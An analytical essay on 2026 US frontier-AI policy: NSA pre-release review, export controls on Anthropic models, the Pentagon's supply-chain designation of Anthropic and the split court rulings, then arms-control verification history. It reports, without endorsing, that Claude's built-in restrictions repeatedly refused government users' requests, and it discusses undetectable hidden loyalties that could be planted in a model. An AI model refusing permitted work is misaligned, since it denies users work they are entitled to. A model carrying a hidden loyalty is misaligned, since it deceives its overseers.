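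### Review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending computers from attack. For example, it gave agencies until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The section on frontier models gave them until 1 August to set up a review.

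Under that section, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber abilities, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. If the model is covered, the order invites the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order doesn't limit how long only those partners have access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

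A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. If banks and power companies get it a few weeks early, they can repair the worst flaws before criminals start looking for them. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help. It partly formalised what leading companies were already doing. In April, Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use it. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

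The section also expressly disclaims any authority to require a permit for developing or releasing a model, and a developer that declines the invitation breaks no rule. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, nevertheless describes a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. The government is a large customer with other powers over the same companies, so few will find it easy to refuse.

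Ropes & Gray also points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA's staff break into foreign computers, so they can probably judge a model's hacking ability better than anyone else in government. Publishing the test would also show hostile states which abilities worry the agency most.

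But the same work gives the NSA an interest in the models it examines. During a month with a model that finds unknown flaws, its staff could look for flaws to exploit rather than report. The order calls for limits on how the government uses its access, but the NSA is among the agencies that draft them. The NSA is also a customer. News reports in April, which Anthropic later filed in court, said it was already deploying Mythos. The review covers only models that companies choose to submit, so the order would not require anyone outside the NSA to test a model that the agency built for itself.

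### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to shut down Fable 5. Export controls require a company to get a license before it sends a controlled item abroad, and they can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. An online model has users in many countries and its developer employs foreign citizens, so restricting foreigners' access can stop the whole service.

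The order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because it only stops officials from reading a licensing power into one section of the order, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The government could therefore require a licence for an AI model less than two weeks after the White House promised not to license them, without contradicting the text.

The security case was that nobody can undo the damage once a hostile intelligence service has used a model to find a way into a power grid. Congress could not have passed a law in time to deal with a single model. Anthropic chose to begin with defensive uses of Mythos, which suggests that the company also saw a danger.

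Critics, including Transformer, object that this was licensing without law. That isn't quite accurate for the export controls, which were based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But Congress wrote that act to regulate exports. It contains no test for when an AI model is too dangerous to offer to customers, and officials didn't publish one.

The controls have since ended, but the government could impose them again on the same basis. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the controls began. Officials could have issued the same controls to keep a dangerous tool from foreign hackers or to punish a troublesome company. The timing doesn't show that anyone wanted to punish Anthropic, but a published threshold would have let outsiders check.

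### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, as the order encourages. A staged release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer correct problems while the model has few users. It also reduces the developer's sales, but a company that knows officials can shut a model down has a reason to release more slowly than it otherwise would. Staging alone can't show whether a company was cautious or under pressure, since Anthropic first released Mythos to selected users before the order existed.

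The agencies finished their framework for pre-release review in August and did not publish it. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But the agencies could tell companies how long a review lasts, who may use the model during it and how to appeal without helping hackers. The order also contains a clause, routine in Trump's executive orders, under which it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer who thinks the NSA misjudged its model therefore has to look for another law to rely on.

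The framework also leaves out open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. One argument for leaving them out is that they usually trail the best closed models, so defenders may already have used a stronger model to find the same flaws. Another is that Chinese developers, who make many of the open models, would be unlikely to submit theirs to the NSA. But an American company that keeps its weights private and watches for abuse now faces a review that a competitor can avoid by publishing its weights. Export rules don't fill this gap because they generally don't cover published software.

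### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before these events, and the court records describe it in far more detail. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had cleared the company to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for the public. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass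 surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could be grave, though a better model might remove that objection. It objected on surveillance because it thought legislators had written the law before AI made it possible to watch people on such a scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

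The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for it, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander might worry about having to phone a software company during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), on a conservative news site. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

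When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the government to use, while the second assumes the government needs it.

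Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Both did so on social media, before the Pentagon had completed the assessment the law requires.

### Two designations in two courts

The formal letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March invoked two different laws, so the case went to two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act lets a company challenge its exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the orders of 27 February in the federal trial court in northern California.

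| | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | In the defence law for 2011 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
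| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She based much of her reasoning on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation. In it, he partly attributed the rise in Anthropic's risk level to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had considered the company a supply-chain risk before the argument became public, although the two limits had been in place for two years.

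The government also failed to defend the main technical claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed model doesn't change, that the company can't reach it on military networks, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and turned to a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future version.

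That fear is reasonable, because researchers can't yet reliably find a hidden loyalty in a model. But any AI company could plant one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its only ground for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company. Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions and insisting on contract terms.

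She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He had to explain to congressional committees why milder measures wouldn't work, but he didn't discuss this in the six identical letters he sent them. The department's regulations required the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

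The government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had stayed silent, and that judges should defer to the military's predictions about risk. Thayer (2026) made a more persuasive case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that national security can't end judicial review, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

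Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and her ruling didn't require it to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering the agencies to stop using its products. But she prohibited the wider punishment, including the ban on private companies' dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no legal basis.

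### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a private company's financial loss against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

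On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. Trump had appointed both judges. The ruling depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that because they follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", Congress must have meant hostile conduct. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Katsas read "manipulate" as closer to "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. Katsas didn't doubt that the company had "noble intentions", RedState reported, but he held that its motives were irrelevant. He distinguished the California ruling because the law in that case refers to an "adversary", while this one refers to "any person".

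The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly in California, came from the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix them. The refusals do show that a developer's training choices can unintentionally get in a customer's way.

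The judges disagreed with Lin on free speech. They accepted that Anthropic's statements had constitutional protection and that the designation harmed the company, but they found no causal link between the statements and the designation. In their view, Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. They excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic later had a chance to respond, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's commentary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

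Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented. She wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading better fits the list of words in the statute, since Congress would hardly have needed "sabotage" and "maliciously" if ordinary control over a product were enough. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress used "adversary" in the older law but "any person" in 2018.

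The majority's reading has large practical consequences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it would now make a supply-chain risk of a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. Almost every software company controls how its product works, and under this reading a supplier that builds in limits for safety reasons could be labelled a risk in the same way as one that builds in something harmful.

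On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) noted that the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 and predicted that it would probably hear this one. The court had not yet decided whether to do so.

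For now, the designation under the 2018 law lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work. In October, the National Law Review advised contractors to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's products and to check any certificate they sign. The order to every federal agency and the ban on all dealings with military contractors remain blocked.

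### Power and motive

Several facts hold whichever court was right. The government has conceded that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic, and has abandoned the claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. The person who assessed the risk for the government was also its negotiator. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same two limits were in force, and hadn't announced that such limits could count as a security risk. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law would let a future defence secretary label a supplier a security risk even if nobody questions its motives.

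The courts disagree about motive, but less than their rulings suggest. Lin considered the posts of 27 February together with the formal designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under the 2018 law. A failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude and wanted it out of its contractors' defence work, but it can't easily explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop, or why a company that sells boots to the army couldn't use Claude for its own accounts. The case that the government retaliated is therefore strong for the sweeping orders and more open to argument for the narrower designation. Even on the designation, the memo's complaints about the press count against the Pentagon, though it had demanded access to Claude for all lawful uses months before Amodei's public refusal, which counts in its favour.

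Comparing Anthropic with its competitors doesn't settle the question. If OpenAI's Pentagon deal contains the limits that Sam Altman described, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for. But Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. If he was right, OpenAI conceded what Anthropic would not, and the Pentagon at least treated the two companies consistently.

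The government's motive matters a great deal to Anthropic's constitutional claims but less to other companies, which have to guess what is safe whatever the motive was. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar action without any findings or hearing. Thirty-eight AI workers, some of them at Anthropic's competitors, warned that the people who understand the technology best would stop discussing its dangers openly. The same uncertainty affects pre-release review, because an engineer who has found a serious flaw in a model may hesitate to report it to an agency that can also penalise the company for reasons it won't explain.

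### What Congress or the courts could have done

The courts provided an uneven check on the government. Lin blocked the sweeping orders on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the company kept most of its business while the case went on. But if the D.C. Circuit has read the 2018 law correctly, Congress gave defence secretaries a very broad power, and judges can't narrow it just because a secretary used it badly. Judges are also wary of overruling the military in wartime, as the April order showed.

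Parts of the system are even harder to challenge. The older supply-chain law contains a clause that appears to bar court review once the government limits disclosure of its decision, although Lawfare, a legal publication, identified several ways Anthropic could get around it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law against arbitrary government action, which was the basis for much of Lin's ruling. A company facing controls like those of June could still bring constitutional claims, but it would lose some of the arguments that worked best for Anthropic in California.

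Congress had already written some safeguards. The older law requires the defence secretary to explain the decision to congressional committees, but Hegseth's letters left out the main part of the explanation. As far as the court record shows, nobody in Congress asked for the rest. A reporting duty is a weak check when legislators don't insist on a proper report.

Legislators could do more by amending the 2018 law to cover only hidden or hostile conduct, as Henderson reads it, and by requiring an assessor who isn't negotiating with the company. The Pentagon would lose very little, because it could still refuse to buy a product whose limits it disliked and write that refusal into its contracts with others. Congress could also decide when the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that elected leaders, not technology executives, must control the armed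 forces, and a rule from Congress would satisfy that principle. It would also give suppliers less reason to write their own limits.

A law on pre-release review could define which abilities make a model subject to examination, limit how long the examination lasts and require a judge's approval to extend it. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October also relies on a court, though Anthropic would benefit from the high bar it sets. For emergencies in which officials would need to act before a judge had time to rule, Congress could let them block a release for a few weeks and require them to justify the block in court afterwards.

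A classified test would complicate that hearing, because the government couldn't disclose the evidence in open court. The secret surveillance court usually hears only the government, since telling the target would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. But an AI company already knows that the government has blocked its model, and some of its staff may have security clearances, so it could answer the evidence in a closed courtroom.

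## Whether states have kept secret-weapons agreements

Anthropic knew within hours that the US government had moved against it, but a government may not learn for decades that a rival has secretly broken a treaty. The best evidence of how states behave when they could cheat undetected comes from treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which, like AI, can be developed in secret. States have kept some of these treaties for a long time, but the largest known breach was of one that had no inspectors.

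### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. A British draft had also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

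When Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it was already planning a bigger germ-weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West and expected the army to pay for catching up. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said the Party would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, the army's leading advocate of germ warfare, also wanted a bigger programme. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise.

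Biopreparat grew to about 45 facilities, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran others. By the highest estimates, the whole programme employed 65,000 people. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had 20,000-litre fermenters and was kept ready to make anthrax by the ton. Scientists bred plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. They also tried to make a bacterium that would release a virus when antibiotics killed it. The weapons the army stockpiled used older strains that had not been genetically engineered.

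As cover, each institute told its neighbours that it did civilian work, which made up about 15 percent of the total, and told many of its employees that they were developing defences against an American attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know about the weapons. Senior officers often didn't know about them either. Zilinskas notes that a two-volume study based on interviews with former Soviet military planners in the early 1990s never uses the word "biological".

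Western governments became suspicious after the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, and Washington protested several times but had little evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg, who judged American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Most accounts date this to October, though Zilinskas gives March. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow.

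Internal Soviet documents in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that in January, before the ambassadors' protest, the defence minister blocked a modest Foreign Ministry plan to tell the Americans more because it would contradict years of denials. The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the programme. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world.

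Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in 1992, twenty years after Moscow signed the convention, and ordered an end to it. That autumn a second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, gave Western governments more details. Russia also promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors. Its negotiators spent years arguing about definitions and demanding matching visits to American laboratories overseas, and the arrangement had collapsed by 1996. Outsiders still can't enter Russia's three military institutes, and Russian officials now deny that the offensive programme existed.

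The secret therefore survived for more than 17 years after the signing, and Pasechnik's defection did more to expose it than all the earlier intelligence work. This supports a proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) to create secure channels for reporting secret AI projects. It also shows that such a report can take many years to come, since thousands of people must have known or guessed something before he left.

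Inspections might have reassured Moscow as well as Washington. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still making germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The US government had made such doubts worse in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", although nobody has found evidence that the campaign influenced the Politburo.

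The same Soviet government behaved differently when it expected inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, it destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched. In late 1986, as countries negotiated a chemical weapons treaty that would bring in foreign inspectors, the Politburo also began to set deadlines for destroying its stocks of germ weapons, though research on new ones continued.

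### How other agreements fared

Most of the other important cases involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully.

| State and agreement | Inspection powers | Breach | How others found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biological Weapons Convention | None | Secret programme until at least 1992 | Defectors in 1989 and 1992 | An admission, later withdrawn; no penalty |
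| Iraq, Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, before 1991 | Visits to sites that Iraq declared | Secret uranium enrichment for a bomb | UN inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme; the IAEA adopted stronger rules in 1997 |
| North Korea, Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Visits to declared sites from 1992; special inspections on request | Undeclared plutonium, then secret enrichment | IAEA samples in 1992; US intelligence in 2002 | A freeze in 1994, withdrawal in 2003, a nuclear test in 2006 |
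| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention, from 2013 | Visits to declared sites; challenge inspections at others | Kept some weapons and used sarin in 2017 | Victims, samples and international investigators | American missile strikes; loss of its treaty vote in 2021 |
| United States and Russia, New START, 2011–2026 | Up to 18 visits a year by each side, satellites and data exchanges | Russia refused visits from 2022; no proven excess of warheads | Russia announced it | The US stopped sharing data; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
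| South Africa, Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1991 | Full IAEA inspection; access to any site by invitation from 1993 | None found | Not applicable | The IAEA found no sign that any weapon remained |

Visits to declared sites are a weak defence against a government that lies in its declarations. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. Syria handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction but kept enough to continue deadly attacks. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection, but Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever conducted one. Members have had this power since 1997, so the obstacle is probably political.

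North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation isn't enough to stop it. Within a year of the first inspections there, IAEA chemists found that the country's plutonium samples didn't match its account of how it had made them. When the agency asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No government was willing to impose a penalty that outweighed the bomb's value to North Korea.

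New START worked better, partly because the weapons it limited were easier to count. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) gives the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers for each country. Launchers are mostly silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see. No treaty has yet tried to count every warhead in storage, which would need new methods. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia then refused to restart them, and in 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States lost much of its view of Russia's arsenal but knew at once that this had happened, whereas a country can breach the biological convention without any such warning.

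South Africa is the clearest success. In 1989 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of six nuclear bombs that the apartheid government had built in secret. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted to the bombs in March 1993. It gave inspectors its production records and let them visit any site and watch workers fill in its nuclear test shafts. The inspectors matched the records against the uranium. But the government had already decided to disarm and wanted to prove it, so the case is poor evidence that inspections can stop a state determined to cheat. South Africa also apparently broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had ratified in 1975. From the early 1980s its military ran Project Coast, which developed poisons and germs for assassinations. The public learned the details mainly from testimony in 1998.

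These cases can't show how often states cheat, because they leave out every undiscovered breach. A historian who assessed the biological convention in 1988 could have listed one suspicious outbreak and no proven violation. If each secret programme had a 5 percent chance of exposure per year, about four in ten would still be secret after 17 years, and the states running them would appear to have complied. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the biological convention has 189 parties and that none has ever withdrawn. That is weak evidence of compliance, because a government has little reason to leave a treaty that nobody checks. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia accuses the United States. These accusations are hard to settle without inspections.

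The record also understates compliance, because states that keep their agreements seldom make the news. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared chemical weapons factories, most of them destroyed under international supervision, and over 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. Governments have also accused innocent states. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

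### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq had stopped most of the work inspectors were looking for, but it obstructed them for years afterwards, partly because it had good reason to distrust them. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM was effective. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in July 1995 its investigators forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons agents. Weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and Iraq handed over a huge collection of documents.

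UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and borrowed experts, spy planes and listening equipment from governments. The United States was meanwhile trying to overthrow Saddam. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US agencies had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for their own purposes.

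Iraq's most sensitive sites were also the places inspectors most needed to see. Saddam lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, so an inspector who interviewed its officers would learn how to get past his guards. On captured recordings, Saddam and his advisers discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the inspections Iraq blocked were at such sites.

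In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating. Whether inspection data helped to choose the targets remains disputed, but Iraqi officials were unlikely to believe afterwards that the inspectors were neutral. Iraq let no UN weapons inspectors back until November 2002. By then the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. They had less than four months to work before the United States invaded.

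After years without inspections, Coe and Vaynman say, American intelligence agencies based their 2002 conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been so good at hiding its earlier programmes that a lack of evidence seemed to prove little, and senior officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had reason to suspect Saddam, who had lied about biological weapons until 1995 and planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. But the spying made it much harder for them to get an honest answer.

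Other governments have made similar complaints. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and accused the agency of paving the way for the attack. The accusation was convenient for a government with things to hide, and no public evidence shows that inspectors helped plan the strikes. But UNSCOM's history makes such accusations easier to believe.

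### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory from this problem. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would usually both be better off agreeing to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals don't agree because states refuse inspections that would reveal too much. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state can nearly always prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect.

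In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a short period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that the watching state notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that cheating puts at risk, because the agreement would collapse. W is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

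[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

The left side is the loss from a collapsed agreement multiplied by the chance of collapse. The agreement collapses if the watcher notices the work or if the weapon is finished and becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With illustrative values of S = 10, W = 40 and k = 1, the watcher must notice at least 22 percent of the time if each period of work has a 10 percent chance of success. If that chance is 20 percent, the watcher must notice about 63 percent of the time, so weapons that can be developed faster need much closer inspection.

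This calculation sets the minimum amount of inspection. The maximum depends on what else inspectors learn. If they learn enough about air defences, troop movements or a leader's bodyguards, the inspecting state may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so the other state will refuse to admit them. An agreement is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the model predicts that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon was, because inspectors could go everywhere. This prediction assumes that thorough enough inspection can always catch a cheat.

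Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq, the period between the world wars and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain opposed general inspections. Its naval chiefs feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war materials were, which might make France doubt British promises of protection. Spies could detect an extra battleship but not an overweight one. Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced over 41,000.

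In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was possible because negotiators found a narrower method. A sensor at the gate of one missile factory could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019. Continued inspections might not have caught that missile, because they would have covered a different factory.

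Coe and Vaynman chose cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is clearly important. But their cases can't show that the problem mattered more than domestic politics or the desire for superiority, which also stopped many agreements. Their theory is also little help in explaining leaders who expect to win an arms race outright.

### Technology woven through civilian life

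Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) extends the argument to it. For any technology with both military and civilian uses, Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely armies and businesses have adopted the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look closely. If the technology is widespread, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

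Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widespread. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the IAEA has to look inside. But an inspector in an enrichment plant learns very little about a country's other weapons, such as tanks, and most governments have accepted the visits. Warships, by contrast, are part of a large industry but look nothing like cargo ships, so governments can limit them without sending anyone aboard.

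Agreements rarely survive when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They sorted 24 weapons technologies by these two features and studied the negotiations over each. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 all fell into the dead zone. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, and they regard its verification problems as support for their theory.

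They expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code, and an inspector who could read that code would learn about every other system built on it. They suggest regulating how states use the technology instead of what they possess. Other states can observe an attack without seeing the software behind it, but only after the harm has occurred.

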